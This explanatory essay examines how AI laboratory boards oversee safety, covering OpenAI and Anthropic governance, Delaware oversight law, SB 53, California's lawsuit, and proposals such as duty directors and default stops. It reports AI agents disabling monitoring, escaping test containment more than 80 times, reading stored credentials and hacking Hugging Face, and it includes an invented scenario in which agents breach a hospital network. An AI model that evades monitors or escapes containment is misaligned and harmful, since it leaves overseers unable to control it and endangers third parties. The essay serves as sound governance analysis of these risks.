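Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, is the only earlier company Fried and Reiter know of that took investors' money while letting self-appointed guardians of a social mission overrule the investors. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to fill only two of the eleven board seats. Independent directors held the other nine and chose their own successors. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever controlled the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive.

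For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disagreements private, and the board sometimes won. The board says that in 2008 it objected to closing a Vermont factory and that Unilever kept the factory open.

In July 2021 the board of Ben & Jerry's decided, against Unilever's wishes, to end sales in the Israeli-occupied territories. The company announced that it would not renew Avi Zinger's licence to make and sell its ice cream in Israel, which expired at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a promise to the announcement that the company would stay in Israel through "a different arrangement". The employees who ran the website worked for him, so the directors had to give their own version to NBC.

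At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, although it had also just published disappointing results. In June 2022, Unilever gave Zinger permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, which was the opposite of what the board wanted.

The directors sued. In a settlement they won $5 million for human rights groups and a commitment to buy Palestinian almonds, then sued again over how Unilever carried out the settlement. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 Mittal and her former colleagues asked a court for permission to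 challenge the changes.

In both companies the directors used a power they believed they had, and the people who ran the business undid the result. Unilever needed eleven months and OpenAI's staff needed five days. The staff could act faster because researchers, unlike a trademark in a legal dispute, can move to another employer within days and take most of what they know with them.

Fried and Reiter treat both cases as warnings about directors with too much power. They call OpenAI's directors "fully insulated" from investors, which was true in law, but investors and staff together reversed the board's most important decision in less than a week. Both cases could equally be read as warnings about boards whose legal powers exceed their practical control. The ice cream case is an imperfect guide to AI safety, because Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott fell outside the board's agreed mission.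 Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

They prefer Anthropic's arrangement because stockholders could vote to end its trust, though they wrote before the share offering changed who holds those votes. They acknowledge that this power also makes it harder for the trustees to protect the public, since trustees who expect to lose such a vote may avoid a costly decision. Gioino adds that neither Sutskever nor Murati gave their new companies guardians of this kind.

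### Who could dismiss Altman today

The operating company's board now has the power to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive. It has nine members including Altman, so five votes would ordinarily be enough. The OpenAI Foundation could also remove him indirectly, because it can replace those nine directors. If only four of them wanted Altman out, they would lose the vote on the company's board. But if Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, agreed with them, the group would have six of the Foundation board's eleven votes. Assuming a simple majority decides, they could replace the company's directors with people who would dismiss him.

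Shareholders other than the Foundation have gained a limited power over the board. Holders of two-thirds of their votes can remove up to a third of the directors, or three of the nine, in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, Microsoft held 27% of the company, and other investors and staff held 47%. Two-thirds of that 74% is a little over 49%, so on those figures the other investors and staff could not have removed a director without Microsoft. Fried and Reiter think the power matters little, because the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seats with people it prefers.

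Directors who dismissed Altman over safety would also have better legal protection than their predecessors. They must now consider only the mission when making safety decisions, and the company's charter protects them from liability for doing so. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object if the Foundation kept directors who acted against the mission.

None of this would stop staff from threatening to leave. OpenAI was worth $852 billion after its March 2026 funding round, more than ten times its valuation in the 2024 share sale, so employees have much more to lose in a crisis. That might lead them to demand Altman's return, or to accept a successor quickly if one were ready. They also have more places to go, because several rivals have caught up with OpenAI. Microsoft has a smaller stake than in 2023, which makes OpenAI somewhat less dependent on a single owner. After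 a share offering, directors would see the market's reaction within minutes.

OpenAI's present board is unlikely to defy executives, staff and investors. D'Angelo is the only director left from the four who removed Altman, and Fried and Reiter presume that the new directors got their seats partly because people expected them to behave differently. Smaller decisions have a better chance of holding, because few people would resign over a delayed model. Kolter testified that the company did not push back when his committee delayed releases.

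### Brockman's growing role

A board that concentrates on the chief executive may also overlook someone else who is running much of the company. During 2026 Brockman took over much of OpenAI's daily management while Altman kept the title of chief executive. Brockman first oversaw products temporarily, when Fidji Simo, the executive in charge of them, went on medical leave. Simo had once been one of the directors who supervised Altman, but later went to work for him. The Indian Express' *OpenAI looks to bring ChatGPT, Codex under one product team* reports that Brockman's role became permanent in May, and PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) reports that Simo left the company in July.

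Brockman now runs products and computing infrastructure, with nearly 1,500 employees under him. CzechCrunch's *V OpenAI roste moc jednoho muže, ale Altman to není* reports talk that he has more say than Altman in some important areas. In August, Brockman told the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that her time at the company was ending, eight months into the job, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a report in The Verge that describes Brockman as the day-to-day boss. Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that he had spent the year building a new leadership team.

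There may be nothing improper about this. Chief executives often leave daily operations to a deputy, and Altman could presumably take the work back. But Brockman is not a director, so the mission-only rule does not bind him as it binds the board. He also has an unusually large financial interest in OpenAI. Evidence at the Musk trial put his stake at nearly $30 billion, according to Dagens PS's *OpenAI:s okända miljardär kliver fram*.

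Some of Brockman's decisions also affect safety without looking like safety decisions. Soon after taking over products, he shut down the app for Sora, OpenAI's video generator, because the company needed the computing power elsewhere. Such choices can also affect how much computing power is left for safety research. The directors could ask to approve how computing power is divided each year, and could question Brockman about it without Altman present.

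Brockman's position would matter even more if the directors wanted to replace Altman. He is an obvious successor, since he already runs much of the company and its staff know him. But he resigned within hours the last time the board removed Altman, and Sutskever's memos argued against him as well as Altman. The directors would need to know before any vote whether he would stay and whether they would want him to.

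## Do directors answer in law for safety failures?

Staff and investors reversed the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in 2023, but a board can also fail by doing nothing. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue directors who ignored a serious danger. In theory, those directors must personally cover the company's losses, but in practice they almost never do.

### The duty of oversight

The duty of oversight began with a lawsuit over Caremark, a health care company that had paid doctors who referred patients to it. The company pleaded guilty to fraud and paid about $250 million, and its shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, because he thought the case against them was weak. But he also wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system for reporting possible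 lawbreaking to them. Before that, directors could generally trust their employees until something looked suspicious.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty in 2006 in Stone v. Ritter, a case about a bank that had paid $50 million after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. According to *AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026), a director is liable if she utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or if she had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Directors usually fail to monitor by ignoring a red flag, a clear warning that something is wrong. The bank's directors won because they had a reasonable system, even though it hadn't worked.

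On either ground, shareholders must show bad faith. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have such a clause. According to Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), the clause does not cover a sustained or conscious failure of oversight, which counts as disloyalty. A director who skims a safety report and misses the point is careless, but one who knows that the board receives no safety reports and does nothing about it may be acting in bad faith.

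For years judges threw out nearly all of these claims at the start. That changed somewhat in 2019 with Marchand v. Barnhill, a case about Blue Bell, a privately held ice cream maker. Listeria from its plants killed three people. The company recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*.

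Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no requirement that managers report such problems to it. The directors argued that the company had followed food safety regulations and that managers had briefed them on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court still let the case proceed. It reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, so the board had to make some effort of its own to oversee it.

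### Boeing's board

Two Boeing 737 Max jets crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors on Boeing's behalf, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the claim. At that stage a judge assumes the shareholders' allegations are true, so she found their case plausible but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

According to the detailed allegations that Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021) describe in *Boeing*, the company's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, although many other aviation companies had one. The audit committee handled risk in general. It knew that engineers had raised concerns about the sensor later implicated in the crashes, but never asked for information about it. Safety was not a regular item at board meetings, and the company's system for employees' safety complaints had no link to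 the board. The directors had given the chief executive full authority over the new plane, and their main concern was how quickly and cheaply Boeing could build it.

Managers took a week to notify the board of the first crash. They then called a meeting but told directors that attendance was optional, and nobody kept minutes. The chief executive blamed the crew and assured the directors that the plane was safe.

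After the second crash, one director urged his colleagues to take safety more seriously and described the procedures at another company. Zurn treated his remarks as evidence that some directors knew they were falling short. This gives a worried director an unfortunate reason to keep quiet, at least in writing, but it is safer to raise the matter before an accident and insist that the board act on it.

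The shareholders used their legal right to inspect company records to show what the board had never discussed. Boeing gave them more than 44,100 documents, and where the minutes did not mention safety, Zurn inferred that the directors had not discussed it. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, mostly to formal records such as minutes and board papers. Those are still the most useful documents for proving that a board ignored a subject, but emails between executives are now harder to get.

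The directors settled for $237.5 million two months after the ruling, so they never faced a trial. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, less up to $29.7 million for the shareholders' lawyers, according to Carrier Management (2021). The directors admitted no wrongdoing, and OPB's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021) reports that none of them had to pay anything. Directors' insurance typically doesn't cover deliberate wrongdoing that a court has established in a final judgment, so both sides had a reason to settle before trial.

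Boeing also agreed to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive, add a director with a background in aviation or product safety, publish yearly safety reports and keep an ombudsperson for at least five years. Fox 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max* quotes the New York State Comptroller, whose funds were among those that sued, as hoping the settlement would protect the flying public. These reforms may have been worth more to passengers than the money, which went to Boeing. The victims' families had to bring their own claims against the company.

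### What the cases mean for an AI laboratory

The lesson for a laboratory's directors is to give a particular committee responsibility for dangerous models and record what it does. Weinstein and colleagues advise boards to match at least the usual practice of their industry. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Alphabet leaves AI to its audit committee, much as Boeing did with aircraft. Alphabet could answer that it has many businesses and that AI is less central to Google than planes are to Boeing, but that argument gets weaker every year.

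SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, whose courts aren't bound by Delaware's cases. Texas also lets a listed company set a minimum stake, as high as 3% of its stock, that shareholders must own before they can sue on its behalf.

Laboratories use AI to monitor their AI, which raises a problem that Boeing didn't have. Bafus and colleagues write that directors who rely on such a system needn't understand its algorithm, but should know what it treats as a risk and act if there is evidence that it misses some risks. OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that agents had disabled its monitoring was such evidence, and so a red flag for any director who read it.

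Most oversight claims still fail, including two over cybersecurity. In 2021 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against Marriott's directors over a data breach, although she observed that boards increasingly need to oversee such risks. In 2022 another judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. The responsible committee had not reported to the full board on cybersecurity for more than two years, but the shareholders had not shown that the directors knowingly let the company break the law or otherwise acted in bad faith. The judge thought poor protection against criminals was closer to a business risk, which courts generally leave to directors.

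A laboratory's board could therefore take a terrible risk with other people's safety without breaching this duty, as long as it considered the risk and broke no law. Any claim for breach also belongs to the company, and damages depend on the company's losses. Suppose a model helps someone poison a town's water, but the laboratory has broken no law and its sales are unaffected. Its shareholders would have almost nothing to recover, and the town's residents could not sue for breach of the duty.

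### Public benefit and charity law

Directors of a public benefit corporation must also consider outsiders' interests, but section 365 of Delaware's corporation law makes this duty easy to satisfy. A decision about how to balance profit against the public's interests satisfies it if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve. Even if they balanced badly, the law does not treat this as bad faith or disloyalty unless they had a conflict of interest or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. A certificate that excuses carelessness would therefore usually excuse bad balancing too.

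Section 367 limits who can sue over the balance. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, 2% would be worth about $17 billion. At Anthropic, which is now listed, $2 million is enough, and many employees could hold that much. A charity worried about AI could also buy $2 million of stock and sue for more caution, though most shareholders who sue would presumably want less. These limits apply only to claims about balancing, so a person with a single share can still bring an oversight claim.

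A charity has no shareholders, so its directors answer mainly to state attorneys general, who can sue to enforce its purpose and ask a judge to remove directors who betray it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have this power over the OpenAI Foundation. The Independent's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* reports that in September 2025, after several deaths connected to ChatGPT, both told OpenAI that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this. Their power is potentially stronger than any that shareholders have, because they don't need to show that OpenAI lost money.

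This system is weak because enforcement depends on two elected officials who have many other cases. Elon Musk asked California to join his lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring, but the state declined in April 2025. It said he had not shown how his case would benefit the public and seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). The suspicion was reasonable, since he had led a $97 billion bid for control of OpenAI two months earlier. But the state could also refuse a critic with better motives, who would then have few other ways to enforce the charity's purpose.

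### Rules written for AI developers

Three recent sets of rules deal with safety inside the laboratories more directly.

| Rule | Dates | What it requires inside the company | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A published safety framework, including internal governance, which the company must follow | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | A similar framework, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
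| Safety chapter of the EU's code of practice | Underlying duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Clear responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking the most serious risks | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's code is a voluntary way for companies to follow the AI Act, which is the source of the fines. A company that doesn't sign the code, such as Meta, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The code comes closest to specifying what a board should do. It expects signers to assign oversight of the most serious risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money and information. SB 53 lets each company decide on its own internal governance, so a company could comply without its directors approving any releases.

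All three laws fine the company, not its directors. California's maximum fine of $1 million is also tiny for companies of this size. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every twelve minutes on average, and 3% of its revenue for the period is almost $1 billion.

SB 53 may matter more to directors through Delaware law. Since the start of 2026, a laboratory that ignores its own safety framework may be breaking the law, not just a promise, and directors who knowingly allow that are much closer to bad faith. Akin warned in March 2026 that the patchwork of AI regulation left boards without a baseline to assure them they had done enough, but the framework is starting to provide one for the largest developers.

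However, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Not For Private Gain describes a second framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code. The new framework omits the older Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities in biology, cybersecurity or AI research. Under the new framework, OpenAI "may" seek outside input on its tests, while the older one commits the company to working with outside testers. The new framework also mostly covers models in use outside the company. OpenAI still publishes the stricter framework, but its lawyers can argue that SB 53 penalties apply only to the weaker one.

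SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The EU's code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, whether or not anyone is hurt, but it isn't clear that this covers a research prototype that nobody in Europe could buy.

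### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the operating company, under two older laws. The unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. It once applied mostly to problems such as smoke and blocked roads.

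The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper supervision. The state also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that the tests were strictly controlled, and that the company broke its own internal policies. The state considers the Hugging Face attack entirely foreseeable and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

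California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed to the public or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that some may have been minor. But California says it can't judge how serious they were because OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages.

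OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand what went wrong, and would keep working constructively with the attorney general. The comparison is partly fair, since Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own tests.

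California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained unfairly and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a judge found that both defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the judge counted every misleading statement or every person who saw one. Either way, an order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

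The complaint names no individual director, although it allows for 100 unnamed defendants. Neither claim is based on charity law, despite the warning in 2025. But the state will presumably ask for the records of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which may show when its members first heard about the escapes. If directors knew early and did nothing, a shareholder could use those records in an oversight claim.

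State officials can also sue executives directly. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, accusing them of ignoring safety warnings and marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding its risks, according to the Florida Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Altman is a director and chief executive, but the accusations in the announcement concern how he ran the business.

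On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's unfair competition law. They asked the court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

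The nonprofits have a harder case than the state. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property, and a judge may hesitate to halt an industry that legislators have chosen to regulate. If the nonprofits won, an order binding all five companies would remove some of the competitive pressure on a cautious board, because its main American competitors would have to stop too.

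### Two ignored warnings

The following company is invented. It is a listed Delaware public benefit corporation controlled by a charity, and the same people sit on both boards. In the framework it published under SB 53, the company promises that agents in hacking tests will have no internet access.

Suppose the head of security writes to every director on 3 March that agents have reached the internet twice. On 20 April she writes again, adding that the company is breaking its framework and asking the board to stop the tests. The chair replies that management is dealing with the matter, and the board discusses neither memo. In June the agents break into a hospital's network. The hospital has to postpone a patient's surgery, and she dies. The company pays $600 million in compensation and loses contracts worth $2 billion.

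The shareholders' oversight claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss, because the directors had two written red flags about the company's most serious risk and learned from the second that the company was breaking the law. It would be hard to argue that the board had no reporting system, since both memos arrived. Anyone who has held at least one share since before March could sue on the company's behalf. Normally the board decides whether a company sues, so the shareholder would also have to show that these directors could not fairly judge a claim against themselves. In the Boeing case, the shareholders showed this for the claims against the directors but did not address it for the claims against the executives, and Zurn dismissed those. If the case succeeded, the directors could owe the company up to $2.6 billion, though a settlement paid by insurers is much more likely.

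A claim that the directors were merely careless would fail if the charter excuses carelessness. Shareholders with $2 million of stock could also argue that the board never balanced anyone's interests. That claim might succeed, because section 365 protects informed decisions and this board made none. The shareholders might win an order to reconsider the tests, but they probably wouldn't get money unless the directors had a conflict of interest.

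The patient's family could not sue the directors for breaching their duties to the company. They could sue the company for negligence, but could sue a director personally only if she had taken part in the wrongdoing. Only California's attorney general could seek fines under SB 53. The attorney general could also seek a court order against further tests and ask a court to remove the charity's directors for neglecting its mission. Those directors would struggle to plead ignorance, because they were also directors of the company and had received both memos in that role.

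Small changes to the facts would change the result. If the board had questioned the head of security for an hour, hired an outside tester and wrongly concluded that it had fixed the problem, the oversight claim would almost certainly fail. If she had written only to the chief executive, the directors would have a better defence, unless they had no system for receiving such warnings. The chief executive would then be the more obvious target, because a Delaware court ruled in a 2023 case about McDonald's that executives also owe a duty of oversight. If the framework had not covered internet access, the shareholders might be unable to point to a law that was broken, and their case would be much more like the one that failed against SolarWinds.

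## Can part-time directors keep up with the pace?

The directors in that invented case had nearly seven weeks between the first memo and the second. In 2026, OpenAI went from its first serious warning about Astra to selling it in only four weeks. At that speed, directors with other jobs could read everything they receive, act in good faith and still be too late.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to publish how often their safety committees meet, or how often Anthropic's trustees do. A reasonable guess for an ordinary committee is four times a year, the average among the bank risk committees that Aebi and colleagues studied, but new models now come out more often than that.

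| Interval in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|
| From one quarterly meeting to the next | About 91 |
| From the release of GPT-6 Astra to that of GPT-6.2 Astra | 76 |
| From the release of Claude Opus 5.5 to that of Claude Fable 5.2 | 48 |
| From the first warning about Astra to its release | 28 |

The Claude dates come from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter post critical of Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the warning about Astra dates from the night of 6 August, when the company concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. A committee that meets every thirteen weeks has about a 31% chance (4 in 13) of meeting in a given four-week period. Directors can hold extra meetings, and OpenAI's probably did, but someone has to realise that they need one.

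AI agents also do more and more of the research between board meetings. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI estimated that in March its agents completed, without help, 23% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026).

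By October each researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days every calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. Over 91 days that is about 520 working days, roughly as many as one employee works in two years. These figures measure how long the agents run, not how much they achieve. The researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's initial training credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

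The gap could grow much wider. Christiano thinks that if AI systems took over all of AI research, the following six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. A quarterly committee would meet about twice in that time.

### Models that stay inside the company

A board's clearest power is over releases, but a laboratory usually uses its most capable models internally first. This is reasonable because a better model can help with research as soon as it is ready, while safeguards for millions of customers take longer.

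Some of these models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff were using "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. It had no plans to release the model and said it routinely trains exploratory versions like this one, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A committee that could only halt releases would have had no decision to make about Model 2.

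Internal models can also access things that a customer's copy can't. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's agents read hundreds of the company's own stored credentials during the Hugging Face incident.

A board that restricts a model's internal use may not slow the laboratory much. On 7 August OpenAI began requiring staff to run Astra in more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power that Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Some of the replacement work may well have been safer, but a director who had voted to restrict Astra could easily have believed she was slowing the company down, when researchers had mostly switched to other models.

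*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want to stop training new models. Several employees also said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are.

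These sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean almost any number. But neither company disputed the main claim in its quoted reply. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

Anthropic's answer is more useful to directors because staff have also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. That might protect the public from misuse, but OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would have no launch to halt just when the models were most dangerous. The committee would then need power over internal use and need to know when that use begins.

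### Deciding before the test result arrives

A board that can't meet in time can decide in advance by writing the triggers used in ordinary board practice into the company's safety framework. Staff then act the same day without calling a meeting, much as a bank trader must stop trading when she reaches her loss limit.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model tested this idea. The company's Preparedness Framework covers models used internally as well as those on sale, and it includes a commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. The framework worked well in one respect, speed. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra within a day and immediately restricted where staff could run it, and no committee could have reacted much faster.

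The framework failed at the next step because it contained no safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI paused some of its training and testing, and on 18 August announced that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, before finishing the update, as Not For Private Gain notes. Staff had only a few weeks to work out what crossing the threshold required them to do.

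A director could have found this gap without technical knowledge. The framework calls for a review at least once a year, and it was last updated in April 2025. If the board had insisted on a review in April 2026 and asked what would happen at the highest level, OpenAI could have written the safeguards months before Astra needed them.

How firmly an advance decision holds also depends on the rules for changing it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes executives who fear that restraint means losing their lead. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, puts more of the blame on the companies. In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he argues that they stalled regulation for years and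 so helped create the race they now use as an excuse.

Anthropic could reasonably reply that a promise from 2023 may not suit the models of 2026. In August the company said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That conclusion may be correct, but a director would need days, and probably expert help, to judge the report's argument, whereas she could see in a minute whether a score had crossed a threshold.

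A board could keep some flexibility by making its rules easier to tighten than to loosen. For example, a stricter threshold could take effect immediately and a looser one only after 90 days. Executives could still correct a bad rule, but they could not relax one just to release a model the following week.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Nine months after dropping its commitment to pause alone, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. Its chief executive announced the delay on 30 November and said that no incident had prompted it. In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on the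 risks can keep up.

The public evidence does not show whether the board or the trustees had any part in the pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei writes that "we" decided and mentions neither body. The directors presumably knew, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share-offering document, as Tech Trenches points out, and American law requires a majority of directors to sign such a document. They may have asked for the delay, approved it or only read about it.

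The role of Anthropic's directors matters because outsiders can't check the delay. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to proceed. The newsletter still accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The directors could settle much of the doubt by confirming the original date and publishing the conditions for starting the run.

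The delay probably had little effect on the arrival of dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Six extra weeks to protect the weights from theft could still be useful. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and safety, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

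Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security work are exempt, and the company calls the wait an experiment. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimated how much each wait would delay two milestones if developers kept to it throughout a period of rapid automation.

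| Wait before use in capabilities research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. But even the shorter wait has a separate advantage for a board, because the most consequential internal use can't begin until the wait is over. Two weeks is long enough for Anthropic's safety and risk committee to read the test results, question the staff and vote.

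### Faster ways for a board to act

The cheapest improvement would be to give the committee a few full-time employees, since OpenAI's apparently has none. They could keep a current list of every unreleased model in use and what each has permission to access, and call the chair when something important changed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. A board could adopt that rule now and have its own staff read each assessment. The staff would be a minor expense for a company whose typical researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. But they could not stop anything themselves, so they would still need a director who is available when they call.

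A standing duty director would solve that problem. Committee members would take turns being available at any hour, with the power to order a stop of perhaps 72 hours. With five members, each would be on duty for about ten weeks a year. No frontier laboratory is known to have such a system. Its weakness is that a director called at three in the morning knows only what the caller tells her. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the hacking test did not need to stop, and a duty director who heard only from them would probably have agreed. She would be better informed if the committee's own staff were also on the call.

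Evaluators placed inside the company could notice a problem earlier. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment but reports that the companies have not given evaluators all the access it implied, partly to protect their intellectual property. Some restrictions are understandable, but evaluators who can't see a model in daily internal use will miss much of what a board needs to know. Evaluators should also be able to contact the safety committee directly. If they report only to executives, directors may still not learn of a problem until the next meeting.

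The strongest proposal is a default stop that only a vote of the directors can end. Normally work continues unless the board intervenes, so a slow board leaves the public exposed to risk. Under a default stop, a slow board delays the company's work instead, which gives executives a reason to inform directors quickly and completely. If OpenAI had used this rule in August, work on Astra would have stopped on the 7th, and the committee would have had to notice the missing safeguards before allowing it to resume.

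If a laboratory had six false alarms in a year and needed five days to arrange each vote, it would lose 30 days of work on its best model, in a race where Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Executives would have a reason to set thresholds too high, and tired directors might start approving every restart by text message. A board could reduce these problems by promising a vote within 48 hours, exempting safety research and requiring a written reason for each restart. It would also have to decide how much work each stop covers, because researchers could move computing power from the stopped model to another, as happened at OpenAI in August.

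## Do the stakes or inexperience explain the strain?

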